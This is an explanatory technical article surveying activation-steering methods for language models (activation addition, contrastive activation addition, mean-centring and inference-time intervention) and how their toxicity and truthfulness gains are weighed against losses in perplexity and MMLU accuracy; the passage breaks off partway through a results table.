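# Steering language models with unpaired example sets: methods and their cost to general capability

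## Activation steering, unpaired examples and the measurement of cost

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning takes more computing power and can damage abilities it was not meant to change. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, computed edits from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. This took between 4 seconds and about 9 minutes, depending on the method, compared with 99 minutes for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning on the same amount of data.

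Many steering methods learn their edit from two unpaired collections of text, one showing the unwanted behaviour and one showing the wanted behaviour. This is convenient because large collections of comments with toxicity labels already exist, whereas somebody usually has to write matched pairs of sentences. Side effects are a harder problem, because an edit strong enough to stop a model from insulting people may also make it worse at everything else.

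### How a transformer predicts the next word, and where an edit can go

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that later steering work builds on. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

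Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. In the phrase "A scared, winged creature", an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the stream at "creature" has to lead to a plausible next word, probably a verb, and attention heads bring in what the earlier words contribute. The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. Each MLP neuron computes a single number from the stream and then adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by that number, back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write a layer as

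$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) After the last layer, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

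Because everything in this design is a sum, there are several natural places for an edit:

- The residual stream itself. The edit adds a vector after some layer, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. Every later layer then works from the altered stream, and what the edit added stays there unless a later layer removes it.
- The output of an attention head, before it joins the stream. A head works in a much smaller space, often 64 or 128 numbers, so the edit touches less of the model.
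- A single MLP neuron, whose output the edit can scale up or down. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats heads and MLP neurons as the basic units of intervention for this reason: both add an identifiable piece to the same stream.

If an edit is the same for every input, such as adding a constant or rescaling a neuron by a constant factor, developers can often fold it into the model's weights once instead of applying it every time the model runs.

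The usual justification for steering a model by adding a vector is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as politeness corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving along the direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which this is true of all concepts, from a weak version, in which it is true of only some. They find support for the weak version, partly from the success of steering itself, but also substantial evidence of nonlinear representations. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law. Researchers therefore have to test whether each behaviour has a usable direction.

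### Source sets, target sets and pairs

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that fit most of the literature. The source set contains examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic sentences, and the target set contains examples of the wanted behaviour, such as non-toxic sentences. Some methods add a control set of neutral inputs on which the steered model should behave as it did before. For toxicity, the control and target sets can come from the same pool, since ordinary harmless text is both what the model should produce and what steering should leave unchanged. If the target is narrow, such as a stock refusal, the control set has to be separate and broad, or the model may learn to refuse everything.

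Examples are paired when each source text has a counterpart in the target set that ideally differs only in the behaviour. For example, "The meeting is on Tuesday, you idiot" and "The meeting is on Tuesday, my friend" are a pair. Examples are unpaired when the two sets are collected separately. The source set might contain "The meeting is on Tuesday, you idiot" and "Nobody asked for your stupid opinion", while the target set contains "The bridge opened in 1932", "I added two references to the article" and "Thanks, that fixed it". No sentence in one set has a counterpart in the other, and the sets can differ in size.

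It may seem that a method which subtracts one activation from another must need pairs. For an averaged vector it does not. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the activations of the source examples at some place in the model, and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ those of the target examples. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i .$$

The mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the set averages because both add up the same terms in a different order. Suppose the source activations are 2 and 4 and the target activations are 7 and 5. Pairing them as listed gives differences of 5 and 1, with a mean of 3. Swapping the partners gives 3 and 3, again with a mean of 3. The set averages are 3 and 6, which also differ by 3. Shuffling the target set therefore doesn't change the steering vector, and the difference between the averages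 can be computed even when the sets differ in size.

Papers describe contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used method of this kind, in both forms. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the CAA vector as the mean of the differences across many contrast pairs. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) writes it as the average over a positive set minus the average over a negative set, with no pairs in the formula. The two formulas give the same vector when the examples are paired one to one.

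The equality depends on plain averaging and on using each example once. A method that scaled every difference to the same length before averaging would produce different vectors from different pairings. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) starts from unmatched activations and matches each positive activation to its nearest negative, so the same negative may be matched to several positives. An average of those differences would give some negatives more weight, so it would generally not equal the difference between the set means. Even where the equality holds, collecting examples as pairs affects what the vector contains. Subtraction cancels out the topic and wording that partners share, while separately collected sets may also differ in subject, length or style.

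The literature is loose about all this. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) states that existing methods, CAA and inference-time intervention among them, all rely on contrastive pairs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) complains that authors use "difference of means" for procedures that are not the same. The three earliest lines of work need quite different data:

- Activation addition needs one pair of prompts. There is no dataset, paired or otherwise, so calling it an unpaired method would be a stretch, though its averaged successors can run on unpaired sets.
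- Inference-time intervention needs answers with true or false labels. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used 5,918 answers to 817 questions, with an average of 3.2 truthful and 4.1 false answers per question. No truthful answer has a designated partner, but each has false siblings that respond to the same question. The topics on the two sides are therefore close to balanced, which two arbitrary collections would not be.
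- Neuron dampening needs two unmatched sets. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, used 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a public collection of Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. This is the plainest case of unpaired data.

### Measuring the benefit

Most toxicity results in this field rest on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from English web text. They scored sentences with Perspective API, Google's automated toxicity detector, and drew 25,000 from each of four bands ranging from harmless to highly toxic. They then split each of the 100,000 sentences in half, using the first half as a prompt to test how a model continues it. Perspective defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It outputs the probability that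 a text is toxic, and a score above 0.5 counts as toxic. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic by this measure. When the researchers sampled 25 continuations for each non-toxic prompt, GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019) still produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of them.

Later steering papers report much lower figures because they count differently. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) generated one continuation for each of 1,000 random RTP prompts and reported the share that a classifier flagged. For Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, the share was 4.2% before steering. That is about 42 texts, so steering can lower the count by a few dozen at most. Their repeated runs reduce the noise, but small differences between methods on RTP still deserve little weight.

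TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity) is a harder set of 2,546 prompts. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested seven chat models on it and found that even models with safety training produced toxic replies. On the four models in the 2025 paper by Rodríguez and colleagues, the unsteered toxicity rate was three to eight times as high on TET as on RTP, which leaves more room to see an effect. For unsteered Gemma 2 2B on TET, Rodríguez and colleagues report a rate of 13.4%, while Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report 18.5% with the same open classifier, so it is safer to compare methods within one experiment than across papers.

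The classifier is the weak part of all these measurements. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgements on 100 texts from GPT-2 and found 80% agreement. They also warned that such detectors rely on swearwords and slurs, and overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. A method that mostly removes bad words could therefore look better than it is. Reproducibility is also a problem, as *TriEval* (2026) points out, because the company can change Perspective between versions. For that reason, Suau and colleagues switched to an open classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, and several later papers did the same. Its agreement with Perspective was 0.66 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is good, but the two are far from interchangeable. Some papers add a language model as a second judge. Rodríguez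 and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to judge the unsteered Gemma outputs. It rated 13.4% of them toxic, while the classifier flagged 4.2%.

The standard test for truthfulness is TruthfulQA, the source of the 817 questions above, which some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice form, evaluators compare the probabilities the model gives to candidate answers instead of having it write one. MC1 measures how often a truthful answer gets the highest probability, and MC2 measures how much of the probability falls on the true answers together. In the open-ended form, the model writes an answer, and two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 grade it, one for truth and one for informativeness. The main score multiplies the two grades, because a model could otherwise score well by replying "I have no comment" to every question.

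### Measuring the cost

Perplexity is the most common measure of cost. It records how badly a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_N$ are the tokens of the text and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each one in turn. A perplexity of 14 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Steering papers usually compute it on a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences, often 20,000 of them, with the steering switched on. Since the sentences are harmless, an ideal edit would leave the number alone. On toxic text the same measure works the other way round, and Suau and colleagues used a rise in perplexity there as evidence that toxic sentences had become less likely.

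Some papers also report the perplexity of the steered model's own output, as scored by a second, unmodified model. This different test measures how closely the text resembles normal language, and fluent text can score well even if it is repetitive or off the subject.

Li and colleagues used two related measures, cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cross-entropy is the quantity inside the exponential above, so it carries the same information as perplexity on a logarithmic scale. The unsteered LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, had a cross-entropy of 2.16 on their sample of web text, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 8.7. KL divergence compares the steered model with the original instead of with a text. For two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ it is $\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. An edit might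 move probability from some words to others without changing average prediction accuracy, and only KL divergence would detect it. However, KL divergence treats every change as harmful, including changes that users would welcome.

None of these measures tests whether the model has retained its knowledge. Most papers test this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences, normally with five worked examples in the prompt ("5-shot"). Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Gemma 2 2B scores about 53% before steering, which is 28 points above guessing, so a drop of 3 points is about a tenth of that margin.

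Perplexity and MMLU can give such different estimates of damage that a paper should report both. In the 2025 experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, adding a CAA vector at every layer of Qwen-7B, an open model from Alibaba, raised Wikipedia perplexity from 10.7 to 12.8, which looks like moderate damage. But MMLU accuracy fell from 74% to 49%, so the model lost about half of its margin over guessing.

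### Gibberish is not toxic

In a clearer failure from the same experiments, DeepSeek-7B, another open model, stopped producing coherent language when a CAA vector was added at every layer. Its toxicity rate fell from 4.3% to 0.07% on RTP and from 18.6% to 0.33% on TET. These were the lowest rates of any method on any of the four models, lower even than those of a model fine-tuned against the classifier that scored the outputs. But perplexity rose from 8.5 to over 1,000, and MMLU accuracy was 23%, about what guessing gives. Rodríguez and colleagues discounted the result, remarking that "random sentences are not toxic".

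Toxicity classifiers are trained to detect abuse, so a meaningless string of unrelated words can receive a low toxicity score. A reported reduction in toxicity therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how the model's other abilities changed. Similarly, a model can score well for truthfulness on TruthfulQA by answering "I have no comment", but the benchmark's designers also included a measure of whether answers are informative.

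Nearly every steering method has a strength setting, and turning it up tends to increase both the benefit and the harm to general capability. Li and colleagues varied the strength of their intervention and found that the combined score for truth and informativeness rose at first, then fell as the intervention got stronger and the answers became less helpful. If they had tested only one strength, a bad choice could have made the method look useless or harmless.

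A trade-off curve for toxicity plots toxicity against a measure of capability, such as MMLU accuracy. The experimenter runs the model at many steering strengths and plots one point for each. The curve starts at the unsteered model and shows how much accuracy the model loses with each further cut in toxicity. Points that no other setting beats on both measures form the Pareto front. If one method keeps more accuracy than another at every level of toxicity, it is better on these two measures whatever the user's priorities. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues drew such curves for strengths from 0 to 10 and cut them off where perplexity had risen by 3 points, to exclude nonsensical output.

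The curve also avoids the problem that strengths have no common unit. In some methods the strength multiplies a vector and has no upper limit, while in others it ranges from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit). Comparing two methods at strength 1 is therefore not very informative.

Many papers instead print a table with one row per method, at the strength that removed the most toxicity within some limit on damage. Suau and colleagues let competing methods raise perplexity by up to 2 points, Rodríguez and colleagues by up to 1 point, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues by up to 5%, with a loss of at most 3% on MMLU. A limit set in points is also looser for a better model, since two points is a 14% increase from a perplexity of 14 and a 33% increase from 6.

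## Activation addition: a vector from two prompts, then from two sets (2023)

Activation addition (ActAdd) builds a steering vector from two short prompts, without any training. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* using GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Researchers had already steered models by adding vectors, but they had searched for each vector with gradient descent, which takes many forward and backward passes through the model. ActAdd needs one forward pass per prompt.

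### The algorithm, with "Love" minus "Hate"

The user chooses a prompt $p_+$ that expresses the wanted property, a prompt $p_-$ that expresses its opposite (or nothing in particular), a layer $l$ and a coefficient $c$, which is the strength. The procedure is then:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before layer $l$, at every token position.
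3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position, and multiply the result by $c$.
4. Run the model on the text it is supposed to continue. Just before layer $l$, add the scaled differences to the stream, starting at the first token, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

At each position $j$ that the steering prompts cover, the edit is

$$h^l_j \leftarrow h^l_j + c\,\big(h^l_{+,j} - h^l_{-,j}\big).$$

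Strictly speaking, the "vector" is a short row of vectors, one for each token of the steering prompts. Later tokens receive no direct edit.

Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL to finish the sentence "I hate you because" kindly, using "Love" as $p_+$, "Hate" as $p_-$, layer 6 and a coefficient of 5. Every text that GPT-2-XL processes starts with the same marker, so the difference at that position is zero and the edit begins at the next one, which holds "I" in the user's text. Suppose, for simplicity, that the stream is one number instead of 1,600, and that it is 9 for "Love" and 2 for "Hate". The difference is 7, which multiplied by the coefficient gives an edit of 35, so a stream of 20 at "I" becomes 55. The model predicts the next word from the last position, "because", which the edit has not touched. Attention heads in layer 6 and above carry the change there. One completion without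 steering was "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and one with the vector was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Adding the vector further along the prompt gave a stronger effect, but editing the very last position reliably broke the grammar, so Turner and colleagues always started at the front. When they added "Love" without subtracting anything, the model kept insulting the reader, but subtracting even a blank space helped.

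At a coefficient of 1, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" is about as long as the residual stream it is added to, and the researchers used it at 10. By their estimate, about 90% of the stream at the edited positions then came from the edit. Surprisingly, the output can stay readable after such large edits, though a vector for talking about weddings produced broken English at a coefficient of 100. A vector's direction seems to matter more than its size. A random vector as long as the anger vector at a coefficient of 1 changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but had little visible effect on the text.

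### What has to be true for this to work

ActAdd assumes that the behaviour lies along one direction in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested this for averaged vectors on 36 datasets, each covering one behaviour. The activations of positive and negative examples formed two tight, separate groups along the line between their means where steering worked well, and overlapped where it worked badly. A developer can therefore check for a usable direction before steering.

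The two prompts also have to isolate the behaviour, and a single pair isn't enough to tell whether they do. "Anger" minus "Calm" made GPT-2-XL's completions angrier, but the same words in lower case had little effect, although their vector was similar in size. Several vectors also failed to work in another model. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" put the tower in Rome in GPT-2-XL's completions but not in Llama-13B's, and the anger vector failed in Llama-13B as well.

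The method still assumes that one shift suits every input, since it adds the same vector to all of them. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that this assumption often fails. In many of the datasets with unreliable steering, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the opposite direction from the one intended, which an average effect can completely hide.

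### The wedding vector

For their running example, Turner and colleagues subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations for a blank space from its activations for the word "weddings". They had the model continue the sentence "I went up to my friend and said" for 40 tokens, and counted the completions that contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". About 2% did without steering, and over 90% did when they added the vector at layer 6, the best layer.

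To measure how much the vector harmed general capability, they compared perplexity with and without it on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a wedding word. With the vector, perplexity fell on sentences about weddings and stayed about the same elsewhere. In a variant of this test, the steered model's perplexity was 0.875 times the original's on wedding sentences and 0.994 times on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave ratios of 0.890 and 1.132. The vector therefore did less harm on unrelated text than this crude prompt.

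However, no single setting in these experiments showed both the 90% success rate and the absence of harm. The 90% figure comes from layer 6, while the perplexity test used layer 16. When the team measured perplexity layer by layer, edits before about layer 9 clearly raised it on an unrelated text about the shipping industry. Edits at layer 16 did not, but they had a weaker effect on the topic than edits at layer 6.

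### Toxicity, sentiment and general knowledge

For toxicity, the researchers used "Love" minus "Hate" on 1,000 random RTP prompts, repeated the sampling five times and scored the continuations with Perspective. For sentiment, they had the model continue 1,000 film reviews in the opposite mood and measured the success rate with a classifier. They tested Meta's OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). "Disfluency" is the continuation's perplexity, measured with a GPT-3 model. "Relevance" measures how close the continuation's meaning is to the prompt's, with a maximum of 1.

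| Test | Model | Score, unsteered → steered | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | .134 → .112 | 8.9 → 13.8 | .369 → .329 |
| | LLaMA-3 | .114 → .108 | 6.3 → 6.7 | .391 → .365 |
| Negative review turned positive (higher is better) | OPT | .445 → .564 | 9.4 → 21.0 | .423 → .363 |
| | LLaMA-3 | .417 → .669 | 6.1 → 15.2 | .426 → .275 |
| Positive review turned negative (higher is better) | OPT | .175 → .432 | 9.0 → 24.2 | .430 → .387 |
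| | LLaMA-3 | .138 → .268 | 5.8 → 8.6 | .437 → .354 |

On OPT, toxicity fell by 16% but disfluency rose by 55%. On LLaMA-3, both changes were much smaller. Turner and colleagues argue, plausibly, that some of the loss in fluency is unavoidable, because a friendly continuation of an abusive sentence is less predictable than an abusive one and so scores as less fluent, however well written it is. This effect is hard to separate from real damage with these measurements, because nobody tested the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on ordinary harmless text.

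The paper's claim that ActAdd preserves general knowledge is based on a test with ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 factual sentences with the last word missing. One is "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". The steered model had the right word among its top guesses about as often as the unsteered one. But the test used GPT-2-XL with the wedding vector, the mildest intervention in the paper, so it provides very little evidence about OPT with the vector that raised its disfluency by half. The researchers did not examine reasoning. Their results support the narrower claim that a topic vector can leave factual recall intact when it is added at a well-chosen layer and low strength.

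The team later weakened its claim in a revised version of the paper, which co-author Gavin Leech posted on his website as *activation addition*. The abstract describes ActAdd as only "sometimes preserving performance" on other tasks, and the team no longer presents it as the best method available. On 2,000 RTP prompts, the vector cut the toxicity of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model from .127 to .101, while disfluency rose from 16.0 to 20.4. On /pol/, a dataset named after a notoriously abusive message board, toxicity fell only from .323 to .305 and disfluency rose from 19.3 to 48.0. Unlike these runs, the earlier ones sampled only from the most likely words at each step. This may have hidden some of the damage, because errors in the less likely words don't affect fluency if those words are never picked.

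### From one pair to hundreds: contrastive activation addition

A vector made from a single pair of prompts includes every difference between them, not only the behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues dealt with this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) by averaging the differences from 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and its two options, for example whether the model consents to developers making its language less formal. The prompts differ only in the final letter, A or B, with one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the letter's position in one layer, took the difference within each pair, and averaged the differences. The shared question cancels, but the letters cancel only if A stands for the behaviour about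 as often as B does.

CAA adds one vector at one layer to every token after the prompt, rather than editing the first few tokens of the prompt, so the edit continues for as long as the model writes. Because the mean of the differences equals the difference in means, later researchers could compute the same kind of vector from unpaired toxic and non-toxic sentences. Some of them also applied it at every layer, as in the experiment that made DeepSeek-7B produce gibberish, so that result isn't direct evidence against the original single-layer method.

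Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 assistant, with 50 held-out questions for each. On the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the answer matching that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For hallucination, adding the vector raised the probability from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.42. Sycophancy was an exception because adding its vector lowered the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. The vectors also shifted free-form answers, as rated by GPT-4, but larger multipliers made the text worse, so the researchers limited the range of multipliers they used.

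"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" concluded that CAA "minimally reduces capabilities", based on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. That claim is stronger than the results justify. Each question was cut down to two options, and the score was the average probability given to the right answer, so guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered model scored 0.63. With steering, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The two lowest, 0.57 and 0.58, came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which is what a developer would want to do. A fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. Most of the other changes were small, and with so few questions a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

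Hao (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that these vectors worsen perplexity, though larger models are more resistant. The vectors worked reliably only on inputs similar to those used to produce them, and using more than about 80 examples brought little further gain. In November 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* still adopted the difference in means as the simpler, well-supported option.

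### Mean-centring: a target set without an opposite

Some properties have no obvious opposite. It is hard to say, for example, what a set of anti-fantasy stories would contain. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) therefore subtracted the average activation over general text from the average over the target set, such as fantasy stories. The two sets don't need to be matched, so the method is fully unpaired.

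They justify the subtraction by splitting each target activation $x_i$ into three parts:

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i .$$

Here $f$ is the direction of the behaviour, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly example $i$ shows it, $b$ is an offset shared by all of the model's activations, and $v_i$ is the part specific to that example. If the $v_i$ are independent and have mean zero, the mean over a large target set approaches $\bar\alpha f + b$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the $\alpha_i$. The mean over general text is roughly $b$. Subtracting it from the target mean leaves roughly $\bar\alpha f$, and the strength setting adjusts the scale.

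The offset is large in the GPT-2 models and masks the behaviour unless it is removed. Jorgensen and colleagues computed which words each vector pointed towards in a late layer of GPT-2-XL. Without centring, the top five words for fantasy, science fiction and sports were identical, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and science fiction gave "humankind" and "interstellar". The researchers suggest that subtracting the "Hate" prompt in an ActAdd pair unintentionally removes the same offset, which would explain why "Love" alone failed.

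The weak step in the derivation is the assumption that the $v_i$ average out. The story sets each consisted of 200 very short stories by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, and any style they all shared would remain in $f$ after averaging. For detoxification, the vector runs from general text to non-toxic comments. Because it uses no toxic examples, it could partly encode what online comments look like.

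In the toxicity test, GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments. The best vector, made from 500 paragraphs of "loving" text written by GPT-3.5, reduced toxicity more than the same vector without centring and more than ActAdd with "Love" and "Hate". A vector from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, without making the text much more cheerful. But Jorgensen and colleagues chose each method's strength by minimising toxicity and measured neither perplexity nor benchmark accuracy. Some of their sample outputs are little more than repeated declarations of love, so the ranking might change if each method's strength were limited to avoid damaging the text.

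Their other main experiment is more convincing, because gibberish would score badly on it. They tested GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, on six small tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. For each task, they averaged the activations from worked examples and added the result to the model's activations as it processed a new input without examples, such as "England:", which it should answer with "London". At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly through the capital and French tasks. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset in a layer did not predict whether it would help there.

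## Inference-time intervention: shifting selected attention heads (2023)

Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds fixed vectors inside a small number of attention heads selected with labelled data. Li and colleagues developed it to make models more truthful. LLaMA-7B often gives false answers to TruthfulQA questions, but a simple classifier trained on the model's activations can usually tell true answers from false ones. The classifier's accuracy was about 40 points higher than the share of true answers the model wrote. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since guessing would give the classifier about 50%. Still, Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model contains information about what is true but doesn't use it when generating answers.

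### Finding the heads and shifting them

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. ITI works as follows:

1. Join each of the 5,918 TruthfulQA answers to its question, with a label of true or false. Run the model on each text and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. Train one linear probe per head on four fifths of the examples. A probe is a classifier that multiplies the head's output $x$ by a vector of weights $w$ and turns the result into a probability, $p(\text{true}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x)$.
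3. Test the probes on the remaining fifth and keep the $K$ heads with the most accurate ones.
4. For each of these heads, choose a direction $\theta$ of length 1 that points from false to true, and measure $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
5. Each time the model predicts a token of its answer, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each selected head.

Many of the probes did no better than chance. The best one, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. The researchers tried various settings on 81 questions and chose 48 heads and a strength $\alpha$ of 15. Multiplying by $\sigma$ scales the shift to how much each head's outputs typically vary. At this strength, a head with a typical variation of 0.1 moves by 1.5, and one with 0.4 moves by 6.

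Let $a_l^h$ be the ordinary output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $Q_l^h$ the matrix that maps it back into the residual stream $x_l$. Leaving out the MLP, the edited layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\big(a_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\theta_l^h\big) = x_l + \sum_h Q_l^h a_l^h + \underbrace{\alpha\sum_h Q_l^h\sigma_l^h\theta_l^h}_{\text{constant}},$$

where $\theta_l^h$ is zero for heads that ITI did not select. Nothing in the last term depends on the text. A developer can therefore compute it once per layer and store it as a bias, a constant that many transformers add at this point anyway, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

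*intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B* is a download of about 0.14 megabytes that contains the whole edit for a Llama 2 chat model. It applies the edit through a software library instead of a stored bias, which makes generation take about 1.8 times as long, and the results can differ slightly. According to *honest_llama*, the code page for the original paper, users who want to follow the original method closely should activate the stored bias only after the prompt.

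### Probe weights or the difference in means

Li and colleagues tried two main choices for $\theta$. One is the probe's own weight vector, which is the direction that most quickly raises the probe's estimate that the answer is true. The other, which they call "mass mean shift", is the average output for true answers minus the average for false ones.

The two can point in quite different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives a proof that, with unlimited data and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both groups, a probe trained by logistic regression finds

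$$w \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}),$$

where the $\mu$ are the group means. Suppose a head outputs only two numbers. True answers are 1 higher on the first number and no different on the second, and within each group the two numbers have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$, but the probe's direction is $(1, -0.8)$. The second number has no average relation to truth, but the probe can use it to cancel out noise in the first. That makes for a better classifier. As an edit, however, it pushes the second number down by 0.8 for every unit added to the first, although true answers are no lower there.

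Steering with the probe's weights assumes that the direction that best separates the examples also changes what the model writes. Steering with the difference in means doesn't require this, but it assumes that true and false answers differ on average only in their truth. If true answers also tend to be longer or more cautious, the vector will include length and caution too.

Li and colleagues compared the directions on LLaMA-7B using two-fold cross-validation. They found heads and directions on half of the questions, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They tuned the strength separately for each direction. The table also includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that finds a direction from pairs of opposing answers without labels showing which answer is true.

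| Direction | Strength | Truthful × informative (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mass mean shift | 20 | 42.3 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

A random shift of 20 standard deviations had almost no effect, so the gains don't come from just disturbing the heads. Mass mean shift gained nearly three times as much as the probe's weights, but it raised cross-entropy by 0.25 rather than 0.05, which increases perplexity by 28% rather than 5%. The table shows that mass mean shift can reach a higher score, but it doesn't show that the method does less damage for the same benefit.

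*The Geometry of Truth* provides independent evidence for using the difference in means. The researchers gave Llama 2 models false statements, such as that the Spanish word "fruta" means "goat", and edited the residual stream to try to make the models label them true. A score of 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones, and 0 means that the edit had no effect. With directions learned from statements about cities, the difference in means scored 0.77 on the 13-billion-parameter model and the probe's weights scored 0.13, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 for the difference in means and 0.55 for the probe's weights.

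### Results on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

Li and colleagues used two protocols for their main results. To compare ITI with prompting, they limited ITI to 5% of the questions, about 41, because only so many examples fit in a prompt. They used two-fold cross-validation for Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B to follow instructions.

| Model | Protocol | Truthful × informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
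|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5% of questions | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 2.16 → 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | Two-fold | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
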